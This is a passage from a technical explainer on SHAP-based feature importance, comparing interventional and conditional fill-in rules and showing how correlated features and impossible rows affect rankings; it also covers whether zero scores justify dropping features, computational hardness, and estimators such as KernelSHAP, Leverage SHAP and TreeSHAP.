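| X1 | 4 | 2.08 | 2.72 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Conditional fill-in credits X2 in both of its columns, but only SAGE ranks X2 above X3. With mean squared SHAP, X2 would overtake X3 only if the coefficient of X1 were above 2.5. SAGE also needs a fill-in rule, and with interventional fill-in it would give 4, 0 and 1 for X1, X2 and X3. An analyst therefore has to know both the fill-in rule and how the software summarises the rows before interpreting a ranking.

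Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a feature the model ignores should get a value of zero. Their simplest example is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, where both features are binary and always equal. Conditional fill-in gives x2 a SHAP value of 0.25 when both are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, even though the function ignores x2. This doesn't break the null-player axiom, because learning x2 changes the expected prediction when x1 is unknown.

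Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find the effect of some inputs, we set them ourselves and observe the output. Setting them doesn't change the other inputs, so we should average over the others' usual distribution, as interventional fill-in does. On this view, SHAP software had been computing the right quantity, but its documentation described that quantity as an approximation to the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues warn other researchers against trying to improve the software with better conditional estimates.

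This argument concerns only the computer program, so it needs no assumptions about what causes what in the world. But it also can't be used to predict what would happen if a patient changed. Overwriting a patient's weight in a spreadsheet leaves the blood pressure column as it was, while losing weight may lower blood pressure. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines scores by interventions on the real features, so the scores depend on why those features are correlated. They equal the interventional scores if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional scores if the features influence each other in a cycle.

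### Two models with the same predictions

Now suppose X2 is an exact copy of X1, and compare two models:

- Model A: 2·x1 + x3
- Model B: x1 + x2 + x3

Since x1 = x2 in every row anyone will ever collect, models A and B always make identical predictions, and no accuracy measure can distinguish them. But the mean squared interventional SHAP values for X1, X2 and X3 are 4, 0 and 1 in model A and 1, 1 and 1 in model B. An analyst who keeps the top two features would choose X1 and X3 after fitting model A, but would face a three-way tie after fitting model B.

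For any number t, the function (2 − t)·x1 + t·x2 + x3 makes the same predictions on real rows, so there are infinitely many such models. Their scores are (2 − t)², t² and 1, which for t = −10 gives 144, 100 and 1. The scores vary with t because interventional fill-in runs the model on rows where x1 and x2 differ. Such rows don't exist, so the data don't constrain the model's output there, and it depends on the training method. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is smallest when the weight is split equally between x1 and x2, as in model B. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is the same for A and B, so the split depends on the software's search procedure.

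So an interventional score describes the particular function that training produced. This is fine for auditing that function but a problem for learning about the features, because another training run could produce an equally accurate function with a different ranking.

Conditional fill-in gives scores of 1, 1 and 1 for both models. It averages predictions only over rows that can occur, so any two models that agree on all such rows get the same scores.

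### What happens on impossible rows

Correlated features cause a similar problem even when they aren't exact copies. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines permutation importance, which also creates hybrid rows because it shuffles one column. Its example is a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the score depends partly on the model's predictions for pregnant men.

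In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. All the features were independent except the first two, which had a correlation of 0.9. Five features, including the correlated pair, had a coefficient of 1. With 2,000 rows, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with that coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. For linear regression, it ranked all the features correctly. When all ten features were independent, it ranked them correctly for all three types of model.

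A smaller simulation shows why this happens. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect on the outcome. Real rows lie near the diagonal where x1 and x2 are similar, while shuffled rows are spread over the whole square. For any point, a decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same rectangular region. In an empty corner, where x1 is high and x2 is low, that region must extend towards the diagonal to include any training rows. Some trees extend it along x1 and others along x2, so the forest's prediction in the corner depends on both features. The importance of x2 came from these corners, because near the diagonal the forest had correctly learned that only x1 matters.

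*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that interventional SHAP has the same weakness. It describes a model with features X1, X2 and a third feature engineered as X1 × X2. When X1 and X2 are known and the third feature is absent, interventional fill-in almost always inserts a value that doesn't equal X1 × X2. The result of 4, 0 and 1 in the earlier three-feature example therefore depends on a linear model that extrapolates perfectly. A random forest fitted to the same data would probably give X2 some interventional credit too.

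Hooker and Mentch also compared two scores on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low when they retrained the model after shuffling the column. They note that someone screening features with the permutation score might have kept temperature instead of the year. Extrapolation may not explain the whole difference, because retraining also lets the model rely on other features in place of the shuffled one. The retrained score is closer to conditional relevance, so the two scores could disagree even for a model that extrapolated well.

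Someone can also exploit impossible rows on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe how researchers built models that discriminated on a protected feature for real people but behaved differently on the hybrid rows that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanation looked fair. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that interventional explanations in general can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, again call such methods flawed and propose replacements that restrict the shuffling or respect the dependence between features.

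### True to the model or true to the data

The best argument for conditional fill-in is that it measures the information a coalition's features carry about the outcome. If f is the best possible predictor of Y, averaging its predictions over rows that match x_S gives the best possible prediction of Y from those features alone. In the row at the start of this section, the best guess for Y given only X2 = 0.5 is 0.8. Conditional fill-in returns this value, while interventional fill-in returns 0, as though X2 carried no information. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compare 26 explanation methods and argue that only conditional fill-in removes features in a way consistent with the axioms of probability.

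Experiments have not settled the dispute, partly because researchers on each side measured accuracy against a standard that presupposed their own method. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for linear models. They show that their conditional method comes closer to the true Shapley values, but they define the true values as the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and found interventional fill-in more accurate. Their standard was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional SHAP value.

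Conditional fill-in has its own serious problem, because the scores depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a duplicated feature. Suppose A and B are fair coin tosses, and the model returns 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. When both are heads, A and B each get a SHAP value of 0.375. If the analyst adds a column C that copies B, A's score rises to 0.417, and B and C get 0.167 each. A now has two and a half times B's score, although the model and its predictions haven't changed. The combined score of B and C, 0.333, is also lower than the 0.375 B had before C was added.

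The extra column can be one that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index as a fifth feature when explaining the model. Body mass index had no importance with interventional fill-in, but with conditional fill-in it had some, and the other features had less. Chen and colleagues say this can help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its proxies even if the developers left that feature out.

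They think the right rule depends on the application, and they illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set the top ones to their average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That ranking is a sensible choice for an applicant who wants to know how to change the bank's decision, but the result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value is the change in the prediction when the feature moves to its average.

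In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking at every position in the list. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, so it can drop a true gene and keep a correlated one. Interventional fill-in then gives the true gene no credit, while conditional fill-in still gives it some. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads coefficients over correlated features, had a similar effect without changing the fill-in rule.

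This supports using conditional fill-in to list candidate genes, but not to find a small set of predictors, because the same sharing of credit also raises the scores of redundant proxies. Interventional fill-in doesn't measure conditional relevance either. When X2 is an exact copy of X1, neither adds information once the other is known, yet interventional fill-in gives X1 a score of 4 under model A.

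Gnasso (2026) uses the conditional version in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* but still describes the choice between the two rules as unsettled, because they estimate different quantities. This seems right, and it means that a confidence interval for one kind of score gives no information about the other.

### Whether a score of zero permits dropping a feature

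Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, with interventional fill-in, a feature can receive no credit on any row and still be unsafe to delete. So an analyst who uses this fill-in and distrusts the ranking can't safely switch to the more modest rule of deleting only the features whose mean absolute SHAP is zero or close to it.

Their counterexample has two features, and the data lie on a ring in the plane. The function clearly varies with the first feature on the ring, but that feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. They found the function with a linear program, which is possible because SHAP values are linear in the function's values. They divided the plane into a grid, required the first feature's SHAP value to be zero on the ring, and maximized the difference between the function's values in two cells with the same second coordinate. The function can take any values off the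 ring, and in the solution these values cancel the credit that the first feature would otherwise receive.

A four-point ring is small enough to check by hand. Let the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally common, and let

f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

Whenever x1 is not zero, x2 is zero, so the prediction equals x1 on every real row. For the row (1, 0), the coalitions have these values:

| Known features | V under interventional fill-in |
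|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | −1 |
| x2 = 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The value of −1 arises because the fill-in draws x2 = 0 half the time, giving a prediction of 1, and x2 = ±1 the other half, giving impossible rows with a prediction of −3. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore ½ × (−1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0, and x2 gets all the credit, which is 1. The SHAP value of x1 is also zero on the other three rows, so an analyst who trusted these scores would delete x1 and keep x2. But x2 is useless for reproducing the predictions, because when x2 = 0, x1 is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

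Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a perfect cancellation. But Hooker and Mentch's simulations show that trained models behave oddly on impossible rows, so there is no general reason to trust a low score.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then prove that the problem disappears if we also check SHAP values on the impossible rows. They define the extended support as every combination of the features' observed values, which in the four-point example is the full grid of nine points. By their Theorem 6, a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function does not depend on that feature there.

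The proof for many features uses Lie algebra, but the case of two features takes only a few lines. Write g1(x1) for the average prediction when only x1 is known, g2(x2) for the average when only x2 is known, and m for the base value. If the SHAP value of x1 is zero at every combination, then

f(x1, x2) = g2(x2) + m − g1(x1)

for all x1 and x2. Fix x1 and average both sides over x2. The left side becomes g1(x1), and the right side becomes a constant minus g1(x1). So g1(x1) is the same for every x1, and f depends only on x2. On the ring this argument fails, because the equation holds only for real rows and we can't average over combinations where it might be false.

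Real scores are rarely exactly zero, which is why Theorem 11 matters more in practice. It assumes that the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and that both the fill-in and the averaging use the extended distribution, in which all the features are independent. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP is then at most ε, there is a function g that ignores the feature and satisfies

average of (f − g)² < d²·ε

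where d is the number of features. The remedy is easy to apply. The analyst shuffles every column of the data separately, gives the shuffled table to the SHAP program, and averages the absolute values as usual. In the four-point example, this raises the mean absolute SHAP of x1 from 0 to 0.5, equal to that of x2. Theorem 12 gives the same guarantee for KernelSHAP, with an added term for the error from using a finite sample.

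The bound is loose, however. The constant prediction 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from f, so its average squared error is at most 0.25 without using any features. Theorem 11 is therefore informative only when d²·ε is below 0.25. With 50 features, ε has to be below 0.0001, and a bar that looks short on a chart usually represents a larger value than that.

The error in Theorem 11 is also an average over shuffled rows. If real rows make up only a small part of the shuffled combinations, g could match f well on average but poorly on the real rows. If no combination is more than M times as common in the real data as in the shuffled data, the error bound for real rows is M·d²·ε. Strong correlations make M large, and if one continuous feature is an exact copy of another, no finite M exists.

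The test can also be too strict. In model B, X2 is an exact copy of X1, so we could delete X2 and use X1 in its place without changing any real prediction. But shuffling the columns breaks the link between them, so X2 keeps a positive score. A near-zero score on shuffled data is therefore a reason to drop a feature, but a larger score is only a weak reason to keep it.

Exact conditional fill-in makes zero scores safe without any shuffling. Averaging the product of a feature's conditional SHAP value and the prediction over the real rows gives the feature's Shapley share of the variance of the predictions. That share is zero only if the feature contributes nothing whenever it is added, including when it is added last. So if the SHAP value is zero on every row, the other features determine the prediction on real rows. But an analyst has to estimate the conditional distributions, and errors in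 the estimates carry over to the scores.

### The guarantee concerns the model

All of these theorems are about the function f and don't involve the outcome Y. Suppose training in the three-feature example went badly and returned f = 2·x1. X3 then has a SHAP value of zero on every real and shuffled row, and deleting it doesn't change the predictions. But X3 accounts for 1 of the 5 units of variance in Y that a good model could explain. The theorem correctly implies that this model doesn't need X3, but it doesn't establish whether the analyst needs it.

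The theorem also shows only that some function without the feature is close to f, not that retraining without the feature will find that function. If the feature's score on the extended support is zero, the analyst can keep the old model and insert any observed value for the missing feature. This would save the cost of measuring it, which may be all a hospital wants. Anyone who refits the model has to check the new model's accuracy separately.

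Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that better methods exist for eliminating features, and they present the shuffling step as a repair for people who already use SHAP in this way.

### Zero scores and logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make another criticism, based on logic, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They consider models whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1, and look for minimal sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set. Relevance in this sense concerns a single prediction of a known function, whereas marginal and conditional relevance concern the outcome.

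One of their functions returns 1 when x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. For the row (0, 0, 1) it returns 0. The fact that x1 = 0 guarantees this on its own, so x1 is the only relevant feature. With all eight rows equally likely, the values of the coalitions are:

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.375 |
| x2 = 0 | 0.25 |
| x3 = 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 0.5 |
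| any set with x1 = 0 | 0 |

The SHAP values are −0.417 for x1, −0.042 for x2 and 0.083 for x3. The two irrelevant features, x2 and x3, get some credit because they change the expected prediction when x1 is unknown. Because the features are independent, interventional and conditional fill-in give the same values, so switching between them would not remove this credit.

Huang and Marques-Silva also show that a relevant feature can score zero. For feature selection, this opposite error is more worrying. One example is a model that returns x2 when x3 = 1 and x1 when x3 = 0. For the row (1, 1, 1), the values x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together guarantee the prediction, but neither does so alone, so x3 is relevant. The SHAP values of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. x3 scores zero because learning it lowers the expected prediction in some feature orders and raises it by the same amount in others.

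In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer the objection that SHAP and logical relevance naturally disagree because they measure different things. Their answer uses adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the model's prediction. They prove that a minimal set of such changes never includes an irrelevant feature, and they conclude that SHAP can lead people to inspect features that have no bearing on the prediction. They also extend the counterexamples to models with more than two classes and features with more than two values.

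This is a fair criticism of SHAP as an explanation of one decision, but it is less damaging to feature selection based on many rows. In the switch, x3 scores zero only on the rows where x1 and x2 are equal. On the other rows its SHAP value is 0.25 or −0.25, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for each of the other two features. By Theorem 6, x3 could not have scored zero on all eight rows, because the features are independent. Every combination of their values therefore occurs in the data, so the function's dependence on x3 cannot be confined to rows that never occur. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that misleading functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but their proof does not show how often training produces one.

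## Computing the scores and measuring the numerical error

Computing the scores exactly requires a value for every coalition of features, and thirty features form 2³⁰ coalitions, or about 1.07 billion. With interventional fill-in and 100 background rows, each value is an average of 100 predictions, so explaining a single row takes about 107 billion predictions. A bar chart based on 1,000 rows takes a thousand times as many. Software avoids this by using the structure of a particular type of model or by sampling coalitions. Sampling adds an error that bar charts usually don't show.

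### When exact computation is feasible

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found one. #P-hard problems are at least as difficult. The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the model, the distribution of the features and the fill-in rule.

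Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, studied conditional fill-in and proved that when the features are independent, computing SHAP values and computing the model's average prediction are equally hard. The average prediction is easy to get from the SHAP values by subtracting their sum from the prediction. To get SHAP values from average predictions, they compute the average prediction under about as many altered feature distributions as there are features, then solve a system of linear equations for the total value of the coalitions of each size.

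The average prediction is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. For logistic regression, computing the average predicted probability is #P-hard, even if every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely. SHAP values for the log-odds are easy to compute, because the log-odds are a linear function of the features.

Dependence between features makes the scores much harder to compute with conditional fill-in. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing them is NP-hard under a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features are independent once one feature is known. This holds even if the model just returns that feature's value. The computation is also #P-hard if the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset.

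*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to interventional fill-in. The table combines the two sets of results. A hidden Markov model generates the features one after another from an unobserved state that changes from step to step.

| Model | Distribution of features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
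| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | independent | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | rows of a dataset | polynomial | hard |
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | hidden Markov model | polynomial | hard |
| Logistic regression (probability) | independent | hard | hard |
| Trees that vote, with the majority deciding | independent | hard | hard |
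| Neural networks with sigmoid units | independent | hard | hard |

SHAP values are much harder to compute when trees vote than when their outputs are added. For voting trees, the problem is hard even if a single reference row supplies all the absent values. To prove this, Marzouk and colleagues start from a logical formula made of m clauses, each involving three variables. Deciding whether any assignment makes all the clauses true is a classic NP-hard problem. They build one small tree per clause, which votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is switched on, and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority is then 1 only if every clause is true and the extra feature is on. When the row being explained is all ones and the reference row is all zeros, the coalitions cover every possible assignment. The extra feature therefore has a positive SHAP value if and only if the formula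 can be satisfied, so even deciding whether a score is zero is intractable in the worst case.

Approximating SHAP values can be intractable too. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) considers rules such as "(fever and cough) or (fever and rash)", with independent features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time method can approximate the SHAP values of all such rules to within a chosen percentage, even if each bracket contains at most two features and nothing is negated. No polynomial-time method can always decide which of two features has the higher SHAP value, either.

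Sampling may still be useful despite these results, because it limits the absolute error, while Arenas and colleagues require a small percentage error even for a tiny score. But the results suggest that sampling will work poorly for scores that are near zero or nearly tied, which often determine where an analyst cuts a ranking.

Researchers keep finding new cases where SHAP values can be computed efficiently. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for tensor networks, a broad family of models, and identifies width as the main obstacle to efficient computation for neural networks with binary weights.

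### Sampling orders of arrival

A Shapley value is an average over the orders in which features can be added, so the simplest estimate is an average over a random sample of orders. Permutation sampling draws an order, starts with every feature absent and adds the features one at a time. Each step gives one draw of the new feature's added contribution. The mean of a feature's draws over m orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's added contribution across orders.

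In the three-feature example, with variance explained as the value, X3 adds 1 in every order, so a single order gives its exact score. X2 adds 2.56 if it comes before X1 and 0 if it comes after, so the standard deviation σ of its contribution across orders is 1.28. With about 84 sampled orders, the gap between X2's score of 1.28 and X3's score of 1.00 equals two standard errors.

Real scores are often much closer. Suppose two features have Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.09, and each feature's added contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2. With m independent orders for each feature, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/m). The gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when the standard error is 0.005, which requires m = 3,200. A gap half as large would require four times as many orders, or 12,800.

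Even with 3,200 orders, the estimated gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because it varies around 0.01. The analyst needs about 6,500 orders per feature for an 80% chance that the estimated gap reaches two standard errors.

With 30 features, 3,200 separate draws for each and two coalition values per draw, one row requires 192,000 coalition values. Using each random order to score all 30 features reduces this to about 99,000, but the estimates for different features are then no longer independent. Both numbers are far below the 1.07 billion coalitions in an exact calculation, but each value may be an average over 100 background rows, and a bar chart needs scores for many rows.

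### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, estimates all the scores at once by regression. It approximates the value of a coalition by a constant plus one number for each feature present. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, the method chooses the numbers φ₁, …, φ_d that minimise

Σ w(S) × [ V(S) − V(∅) − Σ φ(i) ]²

where the inner sum runs over the features in S, and the weights are

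w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

Here C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP treats these two as exact constraints. If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley values.

In the three-feature example, each of the six coalitions of one or two features gets a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns the correct Shapley values of 2.72, 1.28 and 1.00. These values can be correct even when their sums fit the coalition values poorly. For X1 alone, the sum is 2.72 but the true value is 4, and three other coalitions are also off by 1.28.

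With 30 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.033, and a coalition of 15 features has a weight of less than a billionth. KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to these weights and runs the regression on the sample. SHAP's documentation gives the default sample size as 2d + 2,048, which is 2,108 coalitions for 30 features. With 11 features or fewer, the default covers every coalition, so only the fill-in contributes numerical error.

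A small sample can give very wrong answers that still pass a common check. Suppose KernelSHAP samples only the coalitions {X1} and {X3} in the three-feature example. Their values are 4 and 1, and the scores have to add up to 5, so the result is 4, 0 and 1. The scores have the right total because the method forces them to. Checking that SHAP values add up to the prediction therefore doesn't detect this kind of error. (Permutation sampling has the same property, since the changes along each order always add up to the full amount.)

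Theory has only recently caught up with practice here. In 2025, Bhattacharjee and colleagues could still write that no known result bounded how well KernelSHAP approximates the true values. *Adalina* (2026) now gives a bound for an unbiased variant of the method. If no coalition's value exceeds 1 in size, the number of coalitions that guarantees a total error below ε with probability 1 − δ is at most

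(8 d log d / ε²) × log(2/δ)

where the total error is the square root of the summed squared errors. For 30 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to several hundred thousand coalitions, over a hundred times the default. The bound covers the worst case, so a typical run will do better, but it provides no assurance about a run with default settings.

### Pairing, leverage scores and interactions

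Paired sampling is one of the simplest and most effective improvements to KernelSHAP. Whenever the program samples a coalition, it also samples the complement, which contains all the other features. In the three-feature example, {X1} has a value of 4 and its complement {X2, X3} has a value of 3.56. Since the scores add up to 5, the first value gives an estimate of 4 for X1 and the second gives 5 − 3.56 = 1.44. The regression averages the two to get 2.72, which is X1's exact score. Sampling {X3} and {X1, X2} as well gives 1 for X3 and leaves 1.28 for X2, so four coalitions recover all three scores.

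This works because a coalition and its complement show what a group of features adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last. If two features produce an extra c only when both are present, each should get c/2. A group that contains only one of them gets none of c when it arrives first and all of it when it arrives last, which averages to c/2.

Earlier work had shown that paired KernelSHAP is exact if features interact only in pairs. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved that, for any value function, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of features. This holds provided that the sample contains enough coalitions to fit the larger regression. The analyst therefore gets the benefit of the pairwise terms without having to estimate them.

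PolySHAP itself adds interaction terms explicitly and then divides each one equally among its features. The values in the three-feature example fit the formula

V = 4·[X1] + 2.56·[X2] + 1·[X3] − 2.56·[X1 and X2]

where each bracket is 1 if the features in it are present and 0 otherwise. Splitting the interaction of −2.56 between X1 and X2 gives 4 − 1.28 = 2.72 and 2.56 − 1.28 = 1.28.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 features, using 30 randomly chosen rows for each problem and up to 20,000 coalitions per row. Adding more interaction terms consistently made the scores more accurate. With paired sampling, however, PolySHAP only improved on KernelSHAP once it included interactions among three features. This limits its use, because the number of triples grows quickly with the number of features. With 30 features there are 4,060 triples, so the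 full regression with triples has 4,525 terms and needs at least that many coalitions, more than twice KernelSHAP's default. With 101 features there are 166,650 triples. On the problems with 60 or more features, where only a few triples could be included, the gains were modest.

Leverage SHAP (Musco and Witter, 2025) changes how the program samples coalitions. In regression, the leverage of a data point measures how much it can influence the fit. Musco and Witter showed that the leverage of a coalition S is 1/C(d, |S|), so sampling in proportion to leverage gives every coalition size the same total probability. As *RelShap* (2026) describes, the program first picks a size, with all sizes about equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, KernelSHAP's weights put about 26% of the sample on coalitions with one feature present or one missing, while leverage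 sampling puts 7% there.

As Fumagalli and colleagues state the guarantee, roughly d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) coalitions, times a constant, are enough to bring the regression's weighted error within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible, with probability 1 − δ. This bounds the error of the fit, so it is strong only if a sum of single-feature terms describes the coalition values well. In the three-feature example the best fit is poor, and with ε = 0.1 the guarantee would still allow a total error of about 0.57 in the scores.

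The theoretical benefit of leverage sampling depends on the version of the method. In *Adalina*, the bound for the unbiased variant grows at the same rate with and without leverage sampling, but the constant is larger with it. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds a small advantage for the regression version. With leverage sampling, a number of coalitions that grows like d·log²d is enough to control the less predictable part of the error, compared with d·log⁴d for ordinary KernelSHAP. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same weights to a different estimator, which includes each feature with probability t and averages over t from 0 to 1.

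Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, report the largest measured improvements. They fit a flexible model, such as a tree ensemble, to the sampled coalition values and compute that model's Shapley values exactly. They then use the sampled coalitions to correct for whatever the fitted model misses. Across eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, up to 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and up to 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues found that this method matched PolySHAP on many problems but did poorly on a synthetic one with 60 features. They also note that it had a built-in advantage in their tests on tabular data, because the models being explained were also made of trees.

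### TreeSHAP

Tree ensembles do not require sampling coalitions. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed, uses the linearity axiom to explain each tree separately and add up the results. Within a tree, only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a row reaches it, and a path in a tree of depth 6 has at most six features.

The interventional version compares the row being explained with one background row at a time. Consider a leaf with the value c. To reach it, a hybrid row may need some features to come from the explained row (call this set A) and others from the background row (set B). The leaf contributes c to a coalition's value if the coalition contains all of A and none of B. As features arrive in random order, a member of A earns the credit c if it arrives after the rest of A and before all of B. With a features in A and b in B, the chance of this is

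(a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

A member of B loses c if it arrives after all of A and before the rest of B, which happens with probability a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. The program adds up these amounts over the leaves and averages the totals over the background rows, without having to list the coalitions.

Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. If the explained patient has both symptoms and the background patient has neither, then A contains fever and cough, and B is empty, so each symptom gets 80 × 1!/2! = 40.

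The number of steps grows with the product of the number of trees, leaves per tree and background rows. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and 100 background rows, this product is 640,000, compared with 107 billion model runs for the direct method with 30 features.

The path-dependent version needs no background rows, because at splits on absent features it weights the branches by their training-row counts. At splits on known features, it follows the explained row's branch. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives its running time as proportional to trees × leaves × depth², a product of about 230,000 for the same ensemble at depth 6.

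This version only approximates conditional SHAP values, and the results of Van den Broeck and colleagues imply that no polynomial-time algorithm could compute them exactly unless many other problems thought to be hard can also be solved in polynomial time. A more practical defect is that its scores depend on how the trees are built as well as on the function they compute.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Two yes-or-no features are both 1 in 40% of rows, both 0 in 40%, and different in the remaining 20%, split equally between the two cases. The model predicts 1 if both features are 1 and otherwise predicts 0. One tree for this function splits on X1 first and then on X2, and another splits on X2 first and then on X1. For a row where both features are 1, the SHAP values are:

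| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X1 split first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, X2 split first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two features play identical roles in the function and in the data, yet the path-dependent method gives three times as much credit to whichever comes first in the tree. This happens because the method treats absent features inconsistently. In the first tree, if only X1 is known, the algorithm uses the share of rows with X2 = 1 among those with X1 = 1, which is 80%. If only X2 is known, the algorithm reaches the split on X1 before the split on X2, so it uses the overall share of rows with X1 = 1, which is 50%.

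The ranking over all rows also depends on the tree. With the first tree, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.325 for X1 and 0.205 for X2, and with the second tree these values are reversed. Both trees fit equally well, so chance would determine which one the training algorithm built. Filom and colleagues construct a similar pair of trees for continuous features, where the top-ranked feature differs between the two trees for a substantial part of the data.

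Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, show that more data doesn't remove the error in path-dependent SHAP. They trained boosted trees on two features with a correlation of 0.3 and measured each method's distance from the exact interventional SHAP values. As the number of background rows grew, the path-dependent error stayed about the same, while the error of a consistent method fell substantially.

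They also provide such a method, FastPD, which first passes all the background rows through the trees and stores the counts. Its running time depends on the sum of the numbers of background and explained rows, instead of their product. For 20 trees of depth 5 with seven features, and the same 8,000 rows used as background and explained rows, the direct calculation took almost four hours, interventional TreeSHAP about five minutes, and FastPD 1.3 seconds. The path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds, but saving one second is little reason to accept its defects. For CatBoost, a package whose trees use the same split across each level, Filom and colleagues derive an explicit formula for computing the scores of every leaf in advance from the whole training set.

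### Errors from the fill-in

An algorithm that accounts for every coalition can still give inaccurate scores because it has to estimate each coalition's value. With interventional fill-in, most of the error comes from the limited size of the background sample. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows.

In the linear model 2·x1 + x3, the interventional SHAP value of X1 is 2 times the difference between x1 and the background mean. With 100 background rows, the mean has a standard error of 0.1, so a typical error shifts the SHAP value of X1 by 0.2. The shift is the same for every explained row, so averaging over more rows won't remove it. It barely affects this ranking, since the mean absolute SHAP value of X1 only rises from 1.596 to 1.604.

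More complicated models can be more sensitive to the background sample. Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark datasets and split each model into main effects and interactions, which are the components that SHAP values combine. They then compared the average size of the most important components with the results from the full background data. At least one of these components differed by more than 30% in 18 of the datasets with 50 background rows, in 9 with 100 rows, and in 33 with the path-dependent approach. They report that the SHAP package uses no more than 100 background rows, and suggest checking whether a sample of 100 gives nearly the same results as a sample of 200.

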